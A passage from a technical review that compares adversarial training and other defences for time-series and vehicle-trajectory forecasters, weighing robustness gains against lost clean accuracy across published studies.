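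| Krishan and colleagues | Household power | RMSE | 0.076 → 0.080 | 0.291 → 0.095 |
| Krishan and colleagues | Hard disk failure | RMSE | 0.072 → 0.013 | 0.249 → 0.013 |
| Ilbert and Zhang | Wireless traffic | MSE | 0.017 → 0.051 | 0.115 → 0.058 |
| Anand and Pappas | Road traffic | MAE | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| Anand and Pappas | River flow | MAE | 10.6 → 7.4 | 12.1 → 10.1 |
| Anand and Pappas | US births | MAE | 379 → 366 | 380 → 367 |

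Liu and colleagues use the PGD version of the attack, which can alter up to nine series. Krishan and colleagues use an iterated gradient attack, and their error before adversarial training is an average over five budgets. The attack on wireless traffic alters every reading in every window by up to 30% of the range of the training data.

### When the forecaster nearly ignores its input

Adversarial training raised clean error most on wireless traffic. The model trained on no clean windows, and its budget was very large, at 30% of the data's range, or about 1.15 standard deviations. At that budget, the most robust forecaster in the toy demand model ignores its input.

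The adversarially trained wireless forecaster came close to this. A model that always predicted the average volume would have an MSE of roughly 0.26², or 0.068. The ordinary forecaster's MSE was about three-quarters lower than that, but the adversarially trained forecaster's was only about one-quarter lower. Adversarial training improved the robustness ratio from 6.6 to 1.14, but the forecaster lost most of its accuracy advantage over predicting the average.

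Adversarial training lowers the overall error only if more than about 37% of windows are attacked, because it raises the MSE on clean windows by 0.034 and lowers it on attacked windows by 0.057. When Ilbert and Zhang attacked 20% of the windows, the ordinary forecaster had an overall error of 0.037, compared with 0.052 for the adversarially trained one.

Whether adversarial training helps also depends on the size of the attack. When the attacker altered all readings by up to 10% of the range, the ordinary forecaster had an error of 0.036, compared with 0.053 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained forecaster did better only when the attacker could alter readings by about 20% or more. Training against very large attacks can therefore make a forecaster worse against smaller, more realistic ones.

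Krishan and colleagues found a similar mismatch with another defence, which perturbs the gradients inside the network during training. They set the perturbation for medium-sized attacks. Under their smallest one-step attack on the hard disk data, the defended model's error was 0.142, compared with 0.124 for the undefended model.

Ilbert and Zhang's preferred solution keeps the ordinary forecaster and puts two networks in front of it: a classifier to flag altered windows and a denoiser to restore them. This raised the clean MSE by only 9%, to 0.019. Under the strongest attack in the table, its MSE was 0.076, lower than the ordinary forecaster's but higher than the adversarially trained one's. The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean windows, but the denoiser must have done little damage to them, because the clean MSE rose so little.

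The results under attack are probably too favourable to both defences, because the researchers computed every attack on the original forecaster. An attacker who knew about the classifier and denoiser could compute gradients through the whole system.

### Problems with the measured gains

The attacker network appears to help most on Wikipedia page views, where it reduced the error under attack by 65%. But the defended model's error was lower under attack (0.219) than on clean data (0.233), and lower still (0.147) when the attacker could alter only three series. An attacker can always leave the input window unchanged, so the true worst-case error is at least 0.233.

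The attack misses it because it is designed to pull the forecast towards half or twice its original value, rather than to maximise the error directly. This can make an inaccurate forecast better. The low error on altered windows also suggests that the forecaster has adapted to them at the expense of accuracy on ordinary ones.

On the electricity data, whether the defence helped depends on the measure. With nine series altered, training against the attacker network reduced the quantile loss by 9% but raised the average relative error of the mean forecast from 101% to 125%. By relative error, the defended model was worse whenever the attacker could alter three or more series. The defence worked best against the type of attack it was trained on, random attacks of the kind that the attacker network generates. With seven series altered on average by such attacks, it reduced the relative error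 from 132% to 84%.

Each of these figures also covers only a small part of the forecast. For electricity, taxi rides and page views, the figure is the error for one series at the last step of the horizon. On clean data, the error bars from before and after adversarial training overlap for all three datasets.

Krishan and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the error by 72.41% on household power and 94.81% on hard disks. These percentages match the drop from the average error under attack before training to the error on clean data afterwards. If both errors are measured on attacked data, the reduction is 67% on household power and barely changes on hard disks. The researchers do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the new model. If they reused the old attacks, new ones could cause larger errors.

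Anand and Pappas report that training against the detector-limited attack makes a forecaster about 10% more robust than training against an ordinary size-limited attack. They divide the error under attack by the attack's Euclidean length, which gives 0.35 for the detector version and 0.39 for the ordinary one on electricity data. However, the error under attack includes the error the model makes without any attack. Subtracting that first gives 0.28 and 0.27, so the advantage disappears.

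Their gradient attack was also weak. On US births it raised the original model's error by only 0.3%, which leaves almost nothing to defend against. Another attack they describe needs no gradients and multiplies the whole window by a factor chosen to keep the forecast error just below the level at which a simpler detector raises an alarm. To calculate this factor, the attacker needs the true future values but not the model. With that detector, this attack raised the error to 922 on births and 0.261 on road traffic, compared with 380 and 0.069 for the gradient attack. The published results for it cover only the original models, so we don't know whether fine-tuning protects against it.

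On river flow, the fine-tuned model had lower error in every condition tested, both on clean inputs and under attack. The robustness ratio rose from 1.14 to 1.37 only because clean error fell proportionally more than error under attack.

### Why does clean accuracy sometimes improve?

One explanation for the lower clean error is that the attacked windows act as extra training data. When real data are scarce, a model fits accidental patterns, and seeing many attacked variations of each window discourages this. The linear theory supports this explanation, because in it, training with small or moderate attack budgets lowers clean error when there are fewer training examples than weights.

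Fink and colleagues offer this explanation for their results at CERN, where experts had labelled only 1,689 windows. The table shows the percentage of test windows that the network classified correctly on clean data and the percentage that withstood attacks of three sizes. Attack size is the limit on the change shared by both sensors, measured in standard deviations of each sensor's readings. The attacker could also add a smaller independent change to each sensor's readings.

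| Model | Clean | Attack 0.05 | Attack 0.10 | Attack 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 39.2 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 94.3 | 91.9 | 86.2 | 57.8 |

Accuracy under attack improves substantially, by 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points. Accuracy on clean data improves by only 0.4 points, or about one window out of 296, which is too small to need an explanation. This is also a classification task, where robustness tends to reduce accuracy less than in forecasting.

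The forecasting results do not fit the scarce-data explanation well. The household power data contain only about 1,400 daily values, yet clean error hardly changed after training with one-step attacks and rose by 5% after training with iterated ones. In the attacker-network experiments, the Wikipedia record was the shortest of the four, with 792 time steps, and the only one on which clean error rose. The budget may have caused the rise, because it was half the largest past value, which allows very large changes in series with occasional spikes, as page views often have. The wireless forecaster had over 100,000 training windows for just three inputs, so its large loss of accuracy is consistent with the explanation, but its large budget would also explain the loss.

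If attacked windows help only by adding variety, random noise should help too. Liu and colleagues compared the two, and training with noise gave a lower clean error than training with the attacker network on road traffic (0.157 against 0.184) and page views (0.087 against 0.233). The two were close on electricity (0.229 with noise, 0.215 with the attacker network). The attacker network did clearly better only on taxi rides (1.045 against 1.214), where noise did not improve on ordinary training. Noise is therefore the better first choice for a developer who mainly wants better clean accuracy, and it also takes much less computation. Under strong attacks, the attacker network had a lower error than noise training on all four datasets.

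Alternatively, the original models may not have finished training, which is the more likely reason for the 82% fall in clean error on hard disks. Adding attacked copies gives the network more examples in each pass through the data. Results from the same network design were also unstable before any attacks, with test error ranging from 0.07 to 0.31 depending on how Krishan and colleagues divided the data for training and validation.

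Additional training may also explain the lower clean error on electricity that Anand and Pappas attribute to reduced overfitting. They fine-tuned Spacetime against three attacks of very different sizes, and its MAE on clean data fell from 48.2 to between 46.2 and 46.4 each time. If the attacks themselves caused the improvement, we would expect it to vary more. Anand and Pappas do not report a model given the same amount of fine-tuning on clean data, which would separate the two explanations. They also tested on only 50 windows, so the 4% difference could be due to chance.

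A proper test of the scarce-data explanation would compare three models trained for the same number of updates, one on clean windows, one on windows with random noise, and one on attacked windows. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of data would show whether the benefit of training on attacked windows shrinks as the amount of data grows.

### Repairing foundation models

Adversarial training of a forecasting foundation model seems to be untested. Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models without updating the models' parameters and found large increases in error. They suggest that sparse architectures and pretraining on several tasks may improve robustness, but these are choices for developers of new models.

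Other kinds of fine-tuning give some idea of how adversarial fine-tuning might affect ordinary accuracy. Many developers use LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared foundation models with and without LoRA on 30 datasets, without adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on 16 of them, but the median improvement was only 0.6%. It reduced error by more than 5% on three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series, including one of 52% on weekly data from the M4 forecasting competition.

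Adversarial fine-tuning could therefore reduce accuracy even if the attacks themselves did no harm. To measure how much the attacks reduce accuracy, a developer would have to compare the adversarially fine-tuned model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one as well as with the original.

The effect also differs between models. In *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), LoRA reduced TimesFM's squared error on generated series by 9.3% (95% interval 3.9% to 13.5%) but had almost no effect on Chronos.

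*SIFT* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that is closer to adversarial training. It perturbs the input and penalises any difference between the forecasts for the original and perturbed windows. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, but a developer could also apply it to windows altered by an attack. Like the stability penalties that Nguyen and Raff discuss, this penalty could also suppress the forecast's response to real changes.

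The clearest example of a repair that reduced ordinary accuracy does not involve attacks. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) tested whether foundation models can predict how a system responds to an outside input, such as a force on an oscillator. On five kinds of simulated system, TimesFM 2.5 had error scores of about 1.0 and Chronos-2 had scores of 0.84 to 0.93, while a model fine-tuned on simulated systems scored between 0.14 and 0.50.

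The same fine-tuning made ordinary forecasts worse. On hourly series from the M4 competition, the median error relative to a naive forecast rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing an equal number of ordinary series into the fine-tuning data, but the error rose further, to 0.97, barely better than the naive forecast. The added series were weekly, while the test series were hourly. Adding ordinary series may therefore protect a foundation model's accuracy only on similar series, which is a problem for a model meant to forecast series of every kind.

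## Can the cost of adversarial training be reduced? Evidence from vehicle trajectories

Self-driving software needs to predict where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory forecaster takes their recent positions, and often a map, and returns one or more possible future paths. The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, averaged over the horizon. When a forecaster returns several paths, researchers often score only the most accurate one.

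Research on vehicle trajectories provides the fullest evidence on how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Studies from 2022 and 2023 applied several versions of adversarial training to the same forecasters and measured error with and without attacks. The perturbation budget also has a physical meaning here, because lane width and the car's abilities limit what an attacking driver can do.

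### Attacks by driving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, altered one vehicle's recorded path by up to 1 m at each position. A car in the middle of a typical lane can deviate by about that much without entering the next one. They also kept speed and acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. Across ten combinations of three models and three datasets, their gradient attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by an average of 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane's width on average.

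In one simulated case, a car beside the self-driving vehicle drove straight on, but small changes to its path made the model predict a lane change. To give way, the self-driving vehicle would have braked at 12 m/s², harder than its software normally allows. An attack that only queried the model was about as effective as the gradient attack. On Apolloscape, a dataset of urban traffic, the attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by 239% for a single forecast, but by only 142% when it had to mislead every forecast for three seconds.

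Zhang, Hu and colleagues decided against adversarial training because of its computational cost and because it may not protect against attacks with other goals. They tried simpler defences on Apolloscape:

| Defence | Change in clean error | Change in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to training paths, plus smoothing in training and use | +11% | −26% |
| Smoothing all paths in use only | +28% | −13% |
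| Smoothing only suspicious paths in use | +6% | −12% |

Smoothing every path at test time reduced accuracy because the model had trained on unsmoothed ones. The last defence uses a detector for erratic acceleration, which flagged 88% of attacked paths but also 27% of normal ones.

### Why standard adversarial training raises clean error

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied adversarial training to AgentFormer, a transformer that forecasts the paths of several road users together. They used urban driving recordings from the nuScenes dataset and let the attacker change each past coordinate by up to 0.5 m. Standard adversarial training reduced average displacement error (ADE) under attack from 5.09 to 3.81 m, but raised clean ADE by 35%, from 1.86 to 2.52 m. Their own method, RobustTraj, reduced ADE under attack to 2.73 m and raised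 clean ADE only to 1.91 m.

The RobustTraj paper attributes the poor result of standard adversarial training partly to randomness in the forecaster. AgentFormer draws a random list of numbers from a distribution that depends on the past path, and each draw produces a different future. The gradient changes with the draw, so PGD follows inconsistent directions and finds only weak attacks for training. RobustTraj's deterministic attack replaces the random draw with the mean of the distribution and maximises the error of the resulting forecast. The forecaster itself still draws at random when it makes predictions.

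The model may also learn to ignore the past. The forecaster's encoder summarises the past path, and a small change to the path can greatly alter this summary. If attacks make the summaries unreliable during training, the model can lower its loss by relying on them less. Cao, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a similar model that completes a picture of a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise in that quarter, the model generated the same digits whatever input it received.

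To prevent this, RobustTraj trains on clean and attacked paths together and penalises changes in the summary. If c(x) is the encoder's summary of the past path x, the loss is

loss on attacked path + loss on clean path + β · ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖

The penalty needs only a small weight. For a smaller AgentFormer trained with the deterministic attack and the penalty but no clean paths, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 10 increased clean ADE from 2.29 to 2.57 m, while ADE under attack stayed at about 3.8 m.

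The last component addresses overfitting by adding realistic new paths to the training data. RobustTraj generates them with the kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of how a car moves:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)·κ(t)·Δt

position(t+1) = position(t) + v(t)·(cos θ(t), sin θ(t))·Δt

Here v is the speed, θ the heading, a the acceleration and κ the curvature of the path. The method searches for accelerations and curvatures that move a vehicle forwards, backwards, left or right relative to its recorded path, while keeping it in its lane and away from other vehicles.

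The table shows what each component contributed on the smaller AgentFormer, with a 0.5 m budget. Each of the last three rows adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Clean ADE (m) | ADE under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 6.86 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 |
| + penalty on the summary | 2.29 | 3.76 |
| + clean paths | 2.23 | 3.71 |
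| + realistic new paths | 2.14 | 3.69 |

The deterministic attack accounts for nearly all of the improvement in robustness over standard adversarial training. The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in clean error. Standard adversarial training raised clean ADE by 0.70 m and the full method raised it by 0.09 m, and the penalty accounts for 0.32 m of that 0.61 m difference. These shares might change if the researchers had added the components in another order.

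The attacks used in training could also be short. Two PGD steps per batch worked about as well as more, though a single step did worse. Two steps only roughly triple the computation for each attacked batch.

### Is the cost really only 3%?

RobustTraj raised AgentFormer's clean ADE by less than 3%, but its model was also trained on extra realistic paths that the baseline lacked. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) added paths generated in the same way to AgentFormer's ordinary training, and clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. RobustTraj's 1.91 m is 13% above that. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that the extra paths offset much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, and that a developer who cared only about clean accuracy should use the paths without it.

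Differences of a few hundredths of a metre may also be noise. The smaller AgentFormer had a lower error on clean inputs after training against 1 m attacks (2.11 m) than against 0.5 m attacks (2.14 m), although the linear theory predicts the opposite.

The benefit also depends on the attack. RobustTraj's attack limits the size of each change but does not require a path that a car could drive. Cao, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with the attack of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration. With changes limited to 0.5 m, RobustTraj reduced the ADE of the original AgentFormer from 2.62 m to 2.14 m. This is a reduction of 18%, compared with 46% under RobustTraj's attack. Standard adversarial training gave an ADE of 2.86 m, which is worse than the original model's.

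Cao, Xu and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a simple driving planner and attacked a sequence of forecasts, with changes of up to 1 m. The planner collided ten times when using the original forecaster and never when using RobustTraj. This is encouraging, but ten collisions are few, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting. A planner can avoid collisions by braking too often, so a fuller test would also count unnecessary stops.

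### Training on attacks that a car could drive

*AdvDO* examines whether more realistic attacks make better training data. nuScenes gives each vehicle's position only twice a second, too seldom to estimate acceleration accurately. According to Cao, Xiao and colleagues, the highest acceleration in the dataset appears to exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can achieve. An attack that takes its limits from such data can produce impossible paths. About 10% of the paths from the earlier attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues required turns too sharp for a real car.

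AdvDO uses the bicycle model to reconstruct a detailed path through the recorded positions. It then runs PGD on the accelerations and curvatures instead of the positions, and keeps both within the limits of a real vehicle. This attack raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.83 to 3.39 m. The earlier attack raised it to 2.34 m, but only to 1.88 m after Cao, Xiao and colleagues corrected its limits.

They then trained AgentFormer on each attack. The table shows the miss rate, the percentage of forecasts that stray too far from the true path.

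| Training | No attack | Earlier attack | AdvDO attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 28.2 | 34.3 | 44.0 |
| On the earlier attack | 37.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| On the AdvDO attack | 35.1 | 36.8 | 36.4 |

Training on the earlier attack raised the clean miss rate by 9.6 percentage points and also raised the miss rate under that same attack. Training on the AdvDO attack raised the clean miss rate by 6.9 points and protected much better against the AdvDO attack. Cao, Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the unrealistic paths in the earlier attack. However, the AdvDO attack is also stronger, so the experiment does not separate the effect of realism from that of strength.

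Realistic attacks alone do not prevent adversarial training from substantially reducing accuracy on unaltered paths. On these figures, training on the AdvDO attack lowers the overall miss rate only if attackers alter more than about 48% of the paths. This training did not use RobustTraj's penalty or its extra paths.

### Added structure and unfamiliar attacks

Jiao, Liu and colleagues gave the forecaster information about what drivers are doing (*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, 2022; published at a conference in 2023). Their model divides its summary of the past into three parts. The first classifies the vehicle as going straight, moving left or moving right. The second gives the vehicle's time headway, the number of seconds by which it follows the vehicle in front. The third holds everything else.

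The method is semi-supervised because only some recordings have clear labels for direction or headway. For the rest, training only pushes the values towards a realistic distribution. When an attack makes the model misjudge a vehicle's direction, training gives extra weight to correcting that mistake. A variant also mixes clean scenes into the adversarial training.

The table shows ADE on clean inputs, then ADE under an attack that maximises it. For the trained models, each figure is the average result of training on different attacks.

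| Dataset | Original | Standard adversarial training | Added structure | Structure and clean scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 1.43 / 5.17 | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.75 / 3.51 | 1.64 / 3.73 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.20 / 2.67 | 1.07 / 3.33 |
| Apolloscape | 1.78 / 3.93 | 1.87 / 3.68 | 1.87 / 2.90 | 1.86 / 3.17 |

The added structure made the forecaster more robust than standard adversarial training did, but clean error was the same or higher. Mixing in clean scenes brought clean error back to about the level of standard adversarial training and kept part of the gain in robustness. The structure therefore gives more robustness for about the same loss of clean accuracy, but that loss is still large on Argoverse 2, where clean error rose by 35%.

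More varied training data did not always help. One alternative that Jiao and colleagues tested generated extra paths by adding random noise to the model's summary, which raised clean ADE on Argoverse 1 from 1.43 to 2.50 m. In contrast, AdvDO's paths from the bicycle model lowered AgentFormer's clean ADE. The models and datasets differ, but these results suggest that extra paths need to resemble real driving.

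Jiao and colleagues also tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They used three attacks on Argoverse 1. One maximises ADE, one pushes the forecast sideways and one pushes it forwards. The table gives the error in metres, first after standard training and then with added structure. The sideways and forward columns each count only errors in that direction.

| Trained against | ADE attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
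|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.17 / 5.16 | 1.58 / 1.66 | 3.59 / 3.78 |
| ADE attack | 3.76 / 3.24 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 2.66 / 1.45 |
| Sideways attack | 4.28 / 4.02 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 3.01 / 2.52 |
| Forward attack | 3.33 / 3.28 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 1.64 / 1.30 |

Training against any of the attacks gave some protection against the others. Added structure helped against every attack the model had not been trained on, most of all when a model trained against the ADE attack faced the forward attack. In that test, a version without the labels had an error of 1.49 m, close to the full method's 1.45 m, so the labels were not the main reason for the improvement.

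The choice of training attack often mattered more than the added structure. Standard training against the forward attack protected better against the ADE attack (3.33 m) than training against the ADE attack itself (3.76 m). The attack budgets may explain this, since Jiao and colleagues list a limit of 0.3 for the forward attack and 0.2 for the ADE attack. With added structure, training against the forward attack also gave a lower clean ADE than training against the ADE attack (1.65 m compared with 1.85 m). Mixing in clean scenes lowered the clean ADE of the model trained on the ADE attack to 1.62 m but made little difference to the models trained on the other two attacks.

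In further tests, Jiao and colleagues raised the limit on changes to the path from 1 to 1.5 m and used two new attack goals, including the error at the final position. The structured model again did better than standard adversarial training. All these attacks use PGD on the past path of one vehicle, so the results may not extend to very different attacks, such as coordinated driving by several cars.

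### Newer forecasters

RobustTraj's small loss of accuracy on clean data may not carry over to current forecasters. Recent work has tested how vulnerable these forecasters are and tried noise-based defences, but *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes research on countermeasures as very limited. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that much of the research still assumes an attacker with full access to the model.

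In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked three newer, undefended forecasters trained on recordings of German roundabouts. They used an attack from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), which also limits how far the vehicle's future path may change. Without that limit, the altered past might be unable to lead to the recorded future, and a large error would then not reflect a weakness in the forecaster. With changes of up to 1 m, ADE rose from 1.74 to 2.32 m for ADAPT, from 1.36 to 10.2 m for Wayformer and from 1.65 to 14.5 m for AutoBot.

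The last two figures are doubtful measures of adversarial vulnerability. AutoBot's error was also 14.5 m when the limit was only 0.25 m, and when the attack targeted a different model. The attack smooths the altered paths, and this or another processing step may have caused much of the error. A test with the same processing but no attack would show whether it did.

*STEP* also gives some support for training on more varied clean data. Training Wayformer first on the much larger Argoverse 2 and then briefly on the roundabouts, rather than on the roundabouts alone, reduced its clean ADE from 1.36 m to 1.27 m and its error under the 1 m attack from 10.2 m to 9.6 m. However, the researchers computed the attack on the roundabout-only model, so an attack aimed at the pretrained model could do more harm.

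In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a test vehicle to evaluate models that predict the vehicle's own path. Errors on clean inputs were below 0.08 m, but PGD raised the error at the final position to up to about 8 m. The attack altered every input to the model, including the vehicle's own speed and the shape of the road, which another driver could not do.

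Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested randomised smoothing as a defence that takes less computation than adversarial training. They averaged 20 forecasts, adding noise either to past positions or to the controls that produce them, such as acceleration. Paths made by adding noise to the controls are more likely to be drivable. The table shows ADE in metres on the roundabout data at the lowest noise level.

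| Forecaster | Noise | Clean | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| ADAPT | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |

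For ADAPT, noise in the controls lowered both clean error and error under attack, while noise in the positions nearly tripled clean error. For Trajectron++, an older model, every smoothed version at least doubled clean error. Training it with noise in the controls gave by far the best protection but more than tripled clean error. The Trajectron++ results contradict the paper's general claim that smoothing does not compromise accuracy on ordinary data, although the claim roughly holds in the other settings tested when the developer picks the right kind of noise.

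Smoothing can also provide guarantees, as it does for the numerical series discussed earlier. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) notes that more noise tightens the guaranteed bounds but makes the forecasts less accurate. With unlimited noise, the model would predict the same path every time. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies pedestrian forecasts by checking how often they stay within a safe distance of the true path when the input is noisy. Because this check requires the true future path, it can certify a forecaster's performance on recorded scenes but not a forecast made on the road.

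## Can a forecaster be prepared for, or adapted to, changes it has not seen?

A developer can train a forecaster to rely on relations that are likely to last, which requires an assumption about what will stay the same. The developer can also let the forecaster keep learning after deployment, but the feedback it needs comes late when the forecast horizon is long.

### Training for stable relations

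Invariant learning divides the training data into environments, such as years or regions, and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them. Distributionally robust training minimises the largest error over a set 𝒬 of possible distributions:

min over f of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The set may contain the environments themselves, or every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Adversarial training also fits this formula. Its set contains the distributions produced by changing each input window within the perturbation budget while keeping its true future the same.

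Both methods can make a forecaster less accurate on its training distribution. Suppose demand equals coldness plus s times the electricity price plus noise, where coldness, price and noise are independent with variance 1. In the training data, s is 0.8 in 90% of cases and 0.2 in the other 10%. Later, s falls to −0.5 because customers start to use less when prices are high. The table shows the mean squared errors of three forecasters that all give coldness its correct weight of 1 and differ only in the weight they give to price.

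| Training | Weight on price | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 | Training average | s = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 2.54 |
| Distributionally robust | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Invariant | 0 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.25 |

Distributionally robust training raises average training error by 6% and makes the error equal in the two environments. It gives no guarantee for s = −0.5, which is outside the set it trained for. Invariant learning stops using price as an input because the effect of price varies, and this raises average training error by 53%. It has a lower error than ordinary training only if s later falls below 0.37.

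Invariant methods rarely suit forecasting data. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of them need environment labels, which time series usually lack. The methods also assume that the inputs contain everything needed to determine the target, whereas a context window seldom determines the future. The study compared four such methods with ordinary training, using Crossformer, a transformer forecaster. GroupDRO minimises the error in the worst environment, VREx penalises differences in error between environments, IRM learns features for which the same predictor works best in every environment, and EIIL is a version of IRM that infers the environments from the data. The table shows the MSE on later data, averaged over horizons, for weekly flu cases, exchange rates and two electrical transformers.

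| Training | Flu | Exchange rates | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| GroupDRO | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.278 | 1.150 |
| VREx | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.314 | 1.142 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| EIIL | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

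The four methods lowered the error in only seven of 16 cases. Instance normalisation (RevIN) did far better on every dataset, and adding IRM to it changed almost nothing. Most of the shift in these series is therefore probably in their level and scale.

ShifTS, Zhao and colleagues' own method, is based on the idea that a relation can look unstable because the forecaster lacks part of the cause. For example, tomorrow's demand depends on tomorrow's weather as well as today's. During training, ShifTS cuts the past and future covariates into overlapping slices, learns a weight for each slice, and discards those with below-average weights. The forecaster learns to predict the weighted sum of the remaining slices and uses that prediction to improve the main forecast. Because ShifTS includes RevIN, the fair comparison is with RevIN alone, which it beat by 18% on flu cases but by only 1% on exchange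 rates. With iTransformer, a stronger forecaster that already normalises its inputs, the average gain over ordinary training ranged from 5% to 15% across six datasets.

These are all errors on later data. They do not show how much accuracy each method lost on the training distribution, so they do not measure the trade-off in the toy example.

### Rare events and reinforcement fine-tuning

Even when the training record contains unusual events, ordinary training may pay them little attention. If a fraction ρ of windows come from such events, the gradient of the average loss is

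(1 − ρ) · (gradient on ordinary windows) + ρ · (gradient on rare windows)

In *VLBM*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that frequent patterns outweigh rare events such as road accidents and extreme weather. The argument is weaker when the errors on rare events are very large, because the gradients from those events can then be large too.

The method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues learns a small set of shared patterns that describe normal behaviour. It splits each window's internal representation into a stable part, which these patterns can express, and a remainder, and forecasts from both. They prove that a forecaster restricted to the stable part has an unavoidable extra squared error equal to the average squared size of the predictable effect it discards. The invariant forecaster in the toy example has the same kind of extra error when it ignores the price. They assume in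 the proof that normal behaviour and deviations can be separated, and acknowledge that the split works less well when the two are closely linked.

Across 12 tasks, including road traffic matched with records of incidents and lane closures, VLBM's MAE was on average 15.1% lower than that of the strongest alternative, and its MSE was 7.7% lower. VLBM was also the most accurate under ordinary conditions, so a separate path for deviations does not have to reduce accuracy.

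Fine-tuning a foundation model on a limited record creates a similar problem, because the model can fit noise and temporary patterns. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability the model assigns to the true future. *TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model generates several forecasts for the same window, and a reward function scores each part of each forecast for accuracy, short-term variability and frequency content. Training then makes the higher-scoring forecasts more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The accuracy reward is exp(−MSE) on normalised data, so an MSE of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90 and an MSE of 1 gives 0.37.

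Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning with rewards consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning across real forecasting tasks, with both small and large training sets. They attribute the advantage to the variety of forecasts the model generates. This variety may reduce overfitting, but the rewards are based on outcomes in the training data, so they contain no information about how relationships change later. The method also uses the pretrained model's errors to select training windows of suitable difficulty. If this removes the hardest windows, it may remove some of the rare events that a developer most wants the model to learn.

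### What one region of behaviour cannot reveal

Some changes take a system into a kind of behaviour that is absent from the record. A simple system with two attractors shows why data alone may not be enough:

dx/dt = x − x³

The value of x settles at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below zero. The positive numbers are the basin of the first attractor, and the negative numbers are the basin of the second.

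Suppose a network has seen only positive values and has learned the rule there perfectly. For negative values it could have learned

dx/dt = x − x³/c²

for any positive number c. This rule joins the first one smoothly at zero, but it makes the system settle at −c. Every choice of c fits the training data equally well, and more positive data would not help to choose between them.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved a general version for systems with several attractors. If a model class can represent any smooth rule, then under a technical condition it contains infinitely many models that reproduce the observed basins without error but have at least some fixed error elsewhere. A perfect fit to the observed region therefore cannot rule out a wrong model, although the theorem does not imply that training must produce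 one.

A network can fit its training data and still learn the wrong model of a system. Göring and colleagues tested three common types of model on the Duffing system, which behaves like a marble rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained each type 50 times on four paths from one valley. The models reproduced those paths but not the behaviour in the other valley. The same designs learned both valleys when the training data included both.

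Ordinary training can even make a network lose accuracy it already had. In networks that were accurate in both valleys, further training on data from one raised the error in the other about twentyfold and hardly changed the error in the first. Networks that had learned both valleys were also, on average, in narrower minima of the training loss than those that had learned only one, so methods that favour flat minima, such as sharpness-aware training, could make this problem worse.

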